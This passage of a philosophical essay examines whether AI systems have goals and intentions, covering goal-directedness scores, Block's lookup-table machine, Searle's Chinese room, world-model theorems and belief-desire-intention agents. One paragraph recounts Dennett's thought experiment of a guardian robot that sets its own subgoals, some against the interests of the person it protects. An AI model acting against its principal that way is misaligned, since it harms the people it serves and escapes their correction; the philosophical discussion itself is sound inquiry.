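They also tried the measure on a program that crosses a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The best possible play scored 37.8 in natural units when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when the goal was any of three squares, because a system is more likely to reach an easier goal by accident. When they used an algorithm to find the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36 however large the program's actual goal was. The best route always led to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one the program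 was given fitted its behaviour better.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score holds only for the situations in which the system is observed. In CoinRun's ordinary levels, for example, a high score for getting the coin would come with a high score for reaching the end, and only moving the coin separates the two. Kenton and colleagues' test examines how a system responds to such changes, but MacDermott and colleagues object that it requires the modeller to decide which variables describe single events and which describe standing facts, such as how slippery the ice is. If the modeller draws the same mouse example without that distinction, the method no longer finds an agent.

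### No cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and they base much of their argument on changing the mouse's surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard first take away the cheese, so that wandering at random is as good a strategy for the mouse as any other. They say that an unqualified definition like MacDermott and colleagues' would then make the mouse goal-directed towards cheese whatever it did. But the formula gives 0, because when no choice affects the outcome, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a note, but add that 0 is also the highest score possible here, so all behaviours tie. The score is also 0 for a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and for a mouse that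 ends up in the same black hole whichever way it goes, if it cares only about the end result.

The empty maze exposes a different weakness. A hungry mouse that searches every corner also scores 0, although it is plainly looking for something, just as the person hunting for the missing pin is. An experimenter can test whether the mouse is looking for cheese by putting some in the maze on other days. A score of 0 therefore means that these trials contain no evidence of the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

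The next objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may or may not want cheese that it can eat only tomorrow. Experiments can answer some of these questions. Langosco and colleagues separated colour from shape by offering their agent a red line and a yellow gem. But we can always add another condition to the description of a goal, so the experiments would never end. The torpedo would behave the same way whether its goal was ships or their noise.

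McCarthy considered a similar worry and compared it to breaking a code. A codebreaker can never prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message, and McCarthy himself suggested two different sets of beliefs for it and couldn't say which was better. A longer record can rule out very different goals, so a mouse that keeps running towards cheese can't be read as fearing it. Similar goals are harder to distinguish, because "cheese today" and "cheese this week" fit nearly all the same behaviour. People's goals are often just as vague, though. Someone can want to win a tennis match without having any view about the margin, and we don't conclude that she has no goal.

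Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the maze. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. Each decision now depends on the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop, and the standard way of calculating probabilities from such diagrams no longer works. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to consider whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

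This is a serious practical problem for anyone who wants to measure AI systems that interact with people and with one another. Kenton and colleagues ran into a version of it when their method counted a human and a robot as a single agent in an example where the two shared the same goal. But a quantity can be objective and still be very hard to calculate. Three stars have objective masses even though it is hard to predict how they will move under one another's gravity.

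Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the framework used to model it, though they accept that such measurements can be useful in practice. They are right that no single number is *the* goal-directedness of a mouse, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. But that dependence doesn't make the result subjective. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and any two people who use the same frame will get the same speed. Similarly, once researchers have fixed the goal, the options and the situations, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.28 bits for the 0.8 mouse. Dennett had made much the same point when he said that we choose whether to take the stance but not whether it succeeds.

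The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have an exact rule for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, but nobody has a rule for converting a score for the goal of getting cheese into a score for the goal of getting food. Calling one AI system more goal-directed than another therefore means little unless researchers scored both for the same goal in the same situations.

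### Changing a goal from the inside

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of numbers can perform the same task.

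The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. On Butlin's account, a network that has learned only to sort data points has a function but not a goal, so there may have been no goals to find. Rajcic and Søgaard also only read the numbers. They did not change anything in a network to see how its behaviour would change, which is how researchers showed that the Othello network used its record of the board.

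*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes tests that rely on intervention. They are meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. The paper places simple physical systems, organisms and language models on one continuum, and argues that we can use this distinction to decide when it is appropriate to describe a system as an agent.

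An intervention on the maze program could provide evidence that a score alone does not. Suppose researchers find a state inside the program that seems to represent the exit, and they change it to represent a different corner while leaving everything else alone. If the figure then heads for that corner, goes round obstacles and returns to its course after a push, the state was storing a goal that guided the figure's behaviour. In the terms used earlier, the goal is explicit. It also meets List's condition of making the difference to what the system does. Both conclusions hold whether or not anyone finds it convenient to describe the program as wanting something.

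Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are weaker here. Different systems may store the same goal in different ways, but this matters only to someone who wants one detector for all of them, since researchers can test each system separately. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a mouse may learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. An intervention could reveal this if changing the mouse's representation of the colour made it look for something blue instead. It remains unclear how finely to specify the goal, because a state that guides a torpedo towards ships also guides it towards their noise, and we cannot find out which of the two the state represents by changing it.

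Intervention can also distinguish systems that get the same score. A mouse that ran on a lookup table, with a stored move for every position of the cheese, would score the full bit. But changing one entry in the table would change only one move, and an experimenter could not send the mouse after something else by altering any single state.

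## Whether the same behaviour can come without any intention

A mouse controlled by a table of stored moves can behave exactly like a mouse that wants cheese. The central objection to functional accounts of intention generalises from such cases. It holds that no pattern of behaviour is sufficient for having an intention, because two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible surroundings even though only one of them has intentions.

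Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that a system could behave exactly as an intelligent one does without being intelligent. By "intelligent", Block means having any thought or reason at all, not being clever. A system without thought presumably has no intentions either, so the argument also applies to intention.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a machine does well enough to count as thinking if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Block lets the conversation last an hour. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time. He imagines a huge team of programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine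 then needs only a simple procedure:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

Suppose the judge asks Aunt Bertha about her plans, and the machine types that she is taking the four o'clock bus to see her sister. The judge mentions a bus strike, and the machine types that she will ring for a taxi. This looks like an intention, since the end stays fixed while the means change. But one of the programmers, perhaps years earlier, worked out that a taxi would get her there, and nothing in the machine did. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He adds in a note that it would be just as unintelligent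 if the table had come about by a cosmic accident, because it does only the most elementary processing.

Block's lookup table could also control bodily movement. He argues that an intelligent creature could have eyes that deliver coarse pictures in black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. It could then receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a lifetime, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each. A robot built this way would be as plastic and persistent as a person. It would pass Kenton and colleagues' test, provided the table included responses to signs that the ice had changed.

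*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to maintain, because Block can let his critics decide what a thinking being would say and then put those responses in the machine's lookup table.

### The size of the table

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is

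10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store one string, the table would fill 10³²⁰ universes, and it would cover only 100 words, which take less than a minute to say. Most of these strings are nonsense, but leaving them out doesn't help much. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ meaningful strings for an hour's conversation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrives at more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branching points for a tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might type. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

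Nobody will ever build the machine, but that doesn't answer Block's objection. If having an intention *is* behaving in a certain way, then nothing could behave that way without having the intention. One coherent counterexample refutes this, even if it could never exist in practice. Similarly, if someone defined a murderer as a person convicted of murder, we could refute the definition by imagining a murderer who is never caught, even if detectives were in fact infallible.

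The table's size does matter to the more modest claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of intention. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who think Turing meant only that, in the world as it is, a machine that passes his test thinks. If no real machine can hold the table, a real machine that converses well for an hour must be doing something other than looking up its replies. Block doubts even this, suggesting that a small table and some tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. McDermott replies that nobody has found tricks that greatly reduce the number of entries needed without doing real research on how to represent knowledge.

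Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the lookup machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, as the default explanation of what a language model does until evidence refutes it. Language models do memorise and repeat parts of their training texts, but Millière and Buckner argue that the models also blend patterns from those texts flexibly enough to produce new output, which a lookup table cannot do.

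### What the table lacks

In one of McDermott's examples, a judge types that his name is Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. The full table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given, each with its own copy of the rest of the conversation. To make the table smaller, a programmer would rather add one storage location for the name and have later replies copy from it.

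This saves a great deal of space and creates a state with a functional role. An experimenter who changes the stored name to Michio changes every later reply that uses it. In the full table, she would have to change those replies one at a time.

The lookup table is therefore a counterexample to behavioural accounts of intention, but not to functional ones. A functionalist says that Aunt Bertha intends to visit her sister if she has a state that represents the visit, settles what she will do and combines with her other states. If she believes the buses are on strike, this state leads her to ring for a taxi, and if she believes her sister is ill, it might lead her to buy flowers. The table has a record of the conversation so far and a stored reply, but no state that combines with others in this way.

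Block opposed functionalism, and he hoped his argument would deprive its supporters of one defence, that inner differences don't matter if behaviour is the same. But functionalists don't need that defence, because they would judge a system by the causal relations among its inner states. Block uses the same test in a note on another kind of imitation, a robot run by someone following a manual. He says the robot is unintelligent because the causal relations among its states "do not mirror the causal relations among our mental states".

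Dennett's view is more vulnerable to the lookup-table objection because it relies on whether ascribing beliefs and desires predicts behaviour. According to Block, Dennett answered by requiring that a system produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. This requirement excludes the table, but as Block says, it concedes that what happens inside a system matters.

McDermott gives a more radical answer, that a table of stored replies might have the same mental states as the program that produced them. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind so well that we credited it with beliefs and intentions. Other software could run it on every possible conversation in advance and store the results. Programmers often speed up software by storing answers instead of recalculating them, so the table might be only an "optimised" version of a mind. McDermott is right that no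 human need have written the replies, but storing a program's results preserves its outputs and not the interaction of its states. The aim of seeing the sister and the belief about the strike interacted when the program ran, before the judge typed anything.

### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, Searle assumes that a machine has the right program as well as the right replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument is meant to refute functionalism.

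*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) starts from software by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, even though that isn't in the story. Schank's program could also answer no, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

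Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing which, unknown to him, are background information, a story and some questions. He follows English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to which shapes. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Since a computer running these rules as a program would do nothing more than he does, he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. Likewise, if the rules lead him to write the Chinese for "I'm going to order the hamburger", he doesn't intend to order one.

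Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also allows that something made of different materials might have intentionality, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he claims that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality.

### "As-if" intentionality and the thermostat

Searle distinguishes three kinds of intentionality. His own understanding of the word "hamburger" is intrinsic. The word on a menu really does mean something, but its intentionality is only derived. When we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, we are speaking metaphorically, and the door only behaves as if it knew. Searle thinks we talk this way about tools because they extend our own purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* likewise describes a computer's apparent understanding, on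 Searle's view, as "just as-if".

Searle was scathing about McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, he wrote, then the mind is everywhere, and a theory of the mind can no longer distinguish minds from livers. He argued that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious.

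Searle admits that he asserts this without arguing for it, but his list is useful. A functionalist can accept most of it, because a belief can be rational or superstitious only if it responds to evidence and to other beliefs. A thermostat's metal strip responds only to temperature. Searle's objection therefore counts against McCarthy's broad use of the word "belief", but not against the idea that a state's role makes it a belief.

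### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common reply to the Chinese room is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scrap paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He finds it absurd to suppose that he would contain a second subsystem that does, since it would only match one squiggle to the next, with none of the understanding that lets him recognise that the stories in English are about hamburgers.

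McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, calls the man in Searle's thought experiment Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy argues that Jekyll does, if the process meets the other conditions for understanding.

McCarthy's distinction exposes a gap in Searle's argument. A process can have properties that the thing carrying it out lacks. For example, when a computer runs software that imitates an old games console, the imitated console can freeze while the computer keeps working normally. So even if the man has memorised everything, his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the process doesn't understand it. Searle objects that supporters of the systems reply insist, without argument, that the system understands. He would be right if the reply were meant to prove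 that it does, but to block his conclusion, the reply only has to show that the man's ignorance leaves the question open.

Others replied that Schank's program lacked a connection with the world. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, they argued, its symbols for hamburgers would have something to do with hamburgers. Searle points out that by saying this, they concede that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

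But Searle has again looked for understanding in only one part, and we can learn as little about the whole robot from that as we could about the whole torpedo from Jonas's regulator. The robot reply also matters especially for intention, because one state of the robot could represent a hamburger on the table, as the detective's list represents the shopping, and another could make the robot fetch one, as the customer's list guides the shopping. A causal connection does not fully explain what such states are about, since the torpedo is causally connected equally to ships and to their noise. But it does mean that the symbols need not get all their meaning from programmers and users.

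Searle's most direct challenge to functional role is a set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and a man opens and closes the valves according to a program until the right answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because they copy only the formal structure of the brain and not its causal power to produce intentional states. Many people will share his reaction. But a functional role consists of causes and effects, and the pipes have those too. If they lack some further causal power, Searle doesn't say what it is, so his argument gives us no way of finding out whether a new kind of machine has it. (He later argued that intentionality is tied to consciousness.)

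### Whether human intentionality is derived too

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, attacks the distinction Searle relies on. He begins with an American drinks machine that enters state Q when someone inserts a quarter. It also mistakenly accepts some worthless metal discs. The Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 were made from the same metal stock as American quarters, and vending machines cannot tell the two apart. If a drinks company in Panama picks the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, then state Q means "quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle would agree so far, because he thinks the machine's states have only the meaning people give them.

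Dennett next imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. The sleeper can't give the robot instructions for 400 years, so it has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances with other robots and set its own subsidiary goals. Some of these goals may go against the sleeper's interests. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is only derived, then so is ours. On Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, human beings are survival machines whose original purpose was to preserve their genes, much as the robot's was to preserve the sleeper.

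The best response starts from Dennett's own admission that natural selection, unlike the sleeper who had plans for the robot, has no foresight and represents nothing. A menu can get its meaning from people because people mean things, but there was no meaning in natural selection for us to get ours from. Selection may therefore explain how human intentionality arose without being the source of its content, so human intentionality seems to be original in Speaks's sense.

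This defends original intentionality in people but makes it harder to deny to machines on principle. If a process that represents nothing can produce states that are about something in their own right, training might too. Engineers do have intentions, but the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right came from none of them. Dretske, who agreed with Searle that existing computers lack original intentionality, told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire it by learning, but could not have it from the moment it was built. Dennett objects that there is no sharp line between a learning period, when a state is still getting its meaning, and a later period, when the state can be mistaken. He also mentions the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske accepted that, on his view, no beliefs are innate.

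The response doesn't refute Dennett's other conclusion, that there is often no fact about exactly what a state means. When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly or correctly signalled a small dark moving spot. Showing that the frog's intentionality is original doesn't settle which of these the eye signalled.

### World models recovered from behaviour

Block showed that behaviour alone doesn't guarantee any particular inner process. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that competent behaviour does guarantee something about the agent, namely that it contains an accurate model of its surroundings. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is, in each state, to lead to each result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many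 other things as well. The theorem has four conditions:

- The surroundings have a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- The agent always knows which state it is in, and it has at least two possible actions.
- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions on the basis of that goal and what has happened so far. A goal may be a chain of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between chains. For example, a repair robot may either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm.
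- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, then the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for chains of 51 subgoals and 0.03 for chains of 501.

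The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a switch opens a door with probability 0.7, and that a researcher who doesn't know this asks the agent to press it ten times. The agent has to choose whether to aim for the door opening at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, the chance of "at most 6" is only 35 per cent, so the best agent aims for "more than 6". When *r* is 7, the chance of "at most 7" is 62 per cent, so it aims for that instead. The researcher can infer from where the agent's choice changes that the probability is about 0.7.

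Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover such a model from an agent that is only good at single-step goals. They tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and it recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the fourth condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to cover randomness and agents that cannot observe everything.

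Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that an agent's policy encodes a world model. The agent may "contain" a model in this sense without using it, for instance to plan. An agent that only looked up its actions in a table of the best action for every goal, stage of progress and state would meet all four conditions, and the researcher could recover the same world model from it. Similarly, an astronomer could work out something about the moon's orbit from a printed tide table, although the table does not use the orbit.

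Under Millière and Buckner's conditions for representation, the theorem therefore establishes only that the information is there. It doesn't show that some state carries this information and guides behaviour, or that the state can be wrong. The procedure is designed to recover the true probabilities, not what the agent takes them to be. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, which concern information, causes, structure and selected function. A recovered model meets the informational condition and perhaps the structural one, but the causal condition depends on how the agent works, and the functional condition depends on how it came to work that way.

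An experimenter can test whether an agent uses an internal state by changing that state, as researchers did with the Othello network. Richens and colleagues worry that this reasoning may be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt to such a change already assumes that it has a causal model. But the experimenter can make the change without assuming that the agent will adapt, and then observe whether it does or whether its behaviour breaks down.

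The theorem is still useful evidence when combined with the size of the lookup table. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast as the chains get longer, so an agent of ordinary size that handles nearly all of them cannot store an action for each. It must reuse some internal states for many goals, as the programmer's storage location is used for every reply that mentions Pradeep. Those states might be a world model that the agent consults or a large collection of rules of thumb.

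Even a world model that an agent consults is only like the detective's list. It represents what would happen if the agent did one thing or another, not what the agent is going to do. In the theorem, the agent pursues whichever goal it receives as an input from outside.

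## What an intention has that a goal lacks

A thermostat set to 20 °C has a target, and it acts whenever the room gets too cold. But it didn't choose 20 over 18, doesn't work out how to warm the room, and can't give up its target. Some animals may also have goals without intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the purposeful activity of a spider as a lower level of action than what people do intentionally. Philosophers of action disagree about what the higher level adds, but each of their main proposals gives a reason to say that a thermostat has no intentions.

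### The question "Why?"

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells a second version of her pump case, in which a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he can answer that he is operating a pump. If the question is repeated, he can answer that he is pumping water, and then that he is poisoning the people in the house, because he thinks that killing them will bring world peace. The man who pumped only for his wage could have given the earlier answers but not the last one. Anscombe observed that these answers reverse the order of the poisoner's planning, which started from the deaths and worked back to the poison, the pump and his arms.

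Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" does not apply if a man pumping water replies that he wasn't aware he was doing it. If the noise of the pump wakes a baby next door and he has no idea, he wakes the baby, but not intentionally. One act can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another, depending on what the agent takes himself to be doing. Anscombe concluded that people acting intentionally know what they are doing. That may be too strong, since "I didn't realise" usually expresses complete unawareness, and someone can be less than certain of what he is doing without being that unaware.

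A thermostat switches on a boiler because a metal strip bends. Nothing in the thermostat represents switching on the boiler as a way to warm the room. Having an intention doesn't require speech, since a dog can act intentionally without being able to explain itself. A machine could pass a version of Anscombe's test if it stored ends together with the means to them and acted on what it had stored. Anscombe might have rejected this version, because she thought that an agent's grasp of what he is doing is part of the action and not a separate occurrence. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because a machine might give fluent answers to "Why?" that have nothing to do with what made it act.

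### Reasons that cause the action

An agent can have several reasons for an action but act on only some of them. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, would make sense of the trip. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the haircut is Larry's reason because that desire and belief caused him to go. Philosophers who reject causal theories can draw the same distinction by asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is healthy and which she finds delicious. Her reason was her health if she would have eaten it without the delicious taste but wouldn't have eaten it if it had been unhealthy. On either view, an experimenter could look for a machine's reason by changing its states one at a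 time and checking whether it still acts the same way, without relying on what the machine says about itself.

Davidson saw that being caused by a desire and a belief is not enough to make an action intentional. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands open. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson also described one that goes wrong after the agent has acted. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

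The same thing could happen in a machine. Suppose a robot's planning software decides to drop a load, and the computation drains so much power that the gripper fails. The robot's log would show a decision to drop the load and then the load falling, just as it would if the robot had carried out its decision.

One popular reply to such cases appeals to feedback. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hands wider, but the unnerved climber's hands would have moved just as they did. Harry Frankfurt similarly argued that an action needs guidance while it is happening, not just the right cause beforehand. For the case of the wild pigs, other philosophers require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, say instead that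 the climber had no alternative by the time he let go, and that nobody intends the only action available to them. But he had no alternative only because his choices had stopped controlling his hands, so their answer also depends on control.

No reply is generally accepted. Experimenters can at least test for guidance by checking whether the robot's gripper adjusts to a sticky load. Guidance also gives feedback a place in the theory of intention. Feedback may be part of what it takes to carry out an intention, although a thermostat shows that it is not sufficient for having one.

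### Commitment and planning

Davidson at first thought that acting with an intention was only a matter of how actions, desires and beliefs are related. Bratman (1992) calls this a "glue theory" and starts instead with intentions about the future, such as his intention to fly home on Sunday. He asks what such intentions do, without assuming that they must reduce to desires and beliefs.

An intention settles a question about what to do, which a desire alone does not. Davidson later identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman replied that people can decide between options they judge equally good. A man who likes Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally has to pick one for his holiday. If he decides on Daytona Beach, he does not think any better of it than before, but he stops comparing the two and can book a hotel.

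An intention also has to resist reconsideration, since the booking would be pointless if he changed his mind every morning. A hurricane warning would still be a good reason to think again. Once he has the intention, he starts reasoning about means, such as when to travel and where to stay, and each answer raises further questions. His intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention Is Choice With Commitment* (1990), give the example of someone who has one egg and intends to hard-boil it. That person can't rationally also intend to make an omelette, but may well want both. Finally, people track whether their attempts are working and try something else if they are not.

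*Intention beyond desire* (2023) tested for commitment in navigation games. Participants had to reach either of two equally desirable destinations, and the researchers compared their moves with those of an agent driven purely by desire. That agent would have no reason to keep heading for its original destination if a disturbance left it nearer to the other. Across four experiments, the researchers found three signs of commitment that appeared only in people, including persistence with a goal after starting towards it. In their review *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that such persistence saves mental effort, protects a decision from interference and keeps people motivated when no reward is in sight.

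The rule against conflicting intentions has exceptions. A person can reasonably attempt two things while knowing that only one attempt can succeed, such as applying for two jobs that start on the same day. Bratman says that such a person intends to try for each job but doesn't intend to get either. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions. One alternative is to treat consistency as a demand that other considerations can outweigh. This seems simpler, and it fits the fact that people sometimes have conflicting intentions by mistake. A functional account requires only that an agent tends to rule out conflicting intentions.

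A thermostat's setting plays none of these planning roles. It stays the same until someone turns the dial, but this doesn't count as resisting reconsideration, because the thermostat cannot reconsider. The setting also doesn't prevent conflicts with other settings. If the heating in a house is set to 22 °C and the air conditioning to 18 °C, both will run when the house is at 20 °C, counteracting each other.

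### Intentions as data structures

Computer scientists have built Bratman's roles into software. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, his work and an early program, the Procedural Reasoning System, began some thirty years of research on agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Cohen and Levesque developed a logical theory in which an intention is a chosen goal plus rules about when the agent may drop it. In the simplest version, the agent keeps the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible.

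In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain why a practical program needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Their example is an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its beliefs are the part of the program, perhaps a database, that stores information about wind, runways and aircraft. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. For example, it may have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting as many planes as possible onto the runway.

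It could work out the best plan afresh whenever anything changed, as decision theory recommends, but the wind might change again before it finished. Ordinary software does the opposite and runs to the end once it has started, even if its plan has become useless. Rao and Georgeff avoid both extremes by storing the current plan as a separate part of the program's state, which they call its intentions. A simplified control loop looks like this:

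1. Read new information and update the beliefs.
2. Find options that would serve a desire or carry an existing intention further.
3. Discard options that conflict with existing intentions, and choose among the rest.
4. Store the choice as an intention.
5. Carry out the next step of an intention.
6. Drop any intention that the program has achieved or now believes impossible, and start again.

Suppose the program has settled on landing the second aircraft at 19:01. On the next pass, it looks for a way to do this, such as asking the pilot to slow down. It does not offer the same landing slot to a third aircraft. If the wind changes slightly, it adjusts the speed without reconsidering the whole landing order.

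The designer chooses how firmly the program holds to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. It would go on planning for 19:01 after a report that the runway had closed. A single-minded agent would accept the report and drop the intention. An open-minded agent would also drop the intention if its desires changed, for instance if the airline no longer needed the early landing. Rao and Georgeff don't claim that one strategy is right for every purpose.

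### Whether the program intends anything

Labelling a list "intentions" doesn't make its entries intentions. If a programmer renamed the list "X17", the program would direct aircraft exactly as before. A functionalist can accept this, because functionalism holds that an entry's role determines whether it is an intention.

Even if the program is a model of intention, it may also have intentions, because some models have the thing they model. Software that imitates a pocket calculator really does add, whereas a weather program that models a storm produces no rain. Intention looks more like adding if it consists in settling and guiding conduct, since the stored plan in Sydney would settle what the program told pilots to do. Whether the plan's entries are about aircraft is a separate question, on which Searle and the functionalists would disagree.

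Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that no computer can form an intention. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out her argument and replies to it. Baker took from Hector-Neri Castañeda the view that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". This requires a first-person perspective, and Baker held that no description can replace that perspective. Oedipus can demand that people find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. Baker argued that facts given by descriptions like "the killer of Laius" never force anyone to think "it is me", and that a computer following rules has only information of this kind.

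Berkich answers that even people can act intentionally without thinking of themselves as "I". A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he stopped to think "I shall climb this tree". Davidson's account requires an agent to believe that one act will bring about another, but the belief need not contain the word "I", as long as the agent represents itself in some way. Baker herself later distinguished a full first-person perspective from a rudimentary one, like that of a dog that wants a bone and digs where it buried one.

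Berkich also thinks that Baker treated every machine like a clockwork toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disc. Other machines can sense obstacles, learn from mistakes or write new programs, so their information need not come from a programmer. His best example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control gave them destinations, but they made their own maps and compared routes. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

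His reply weakens the demand for an explicit "I". A rover does have to identify which vehicle on its map it is, but it can do so by linking one position on the map to its own wheels. The rovers are less convincing as examples of intention, because comparing routes shows only reasoning about means. Berkich does not say whether they kept to a route when another became slightly better, or rejected new plans that conflicted with it. The air-traffic program is a stronger example on those points, though its objectives come from outside. Bratman's roles don't settle whether intending also requires experience.

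### Intended outcomes and side effects

An agent foresees many results that it doesn't intend. In an example from lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues, someone who goes to the dentist may expect pain but doesn't intend to suffer it. If the treatment is painless, he won't look for another way to feel pain.

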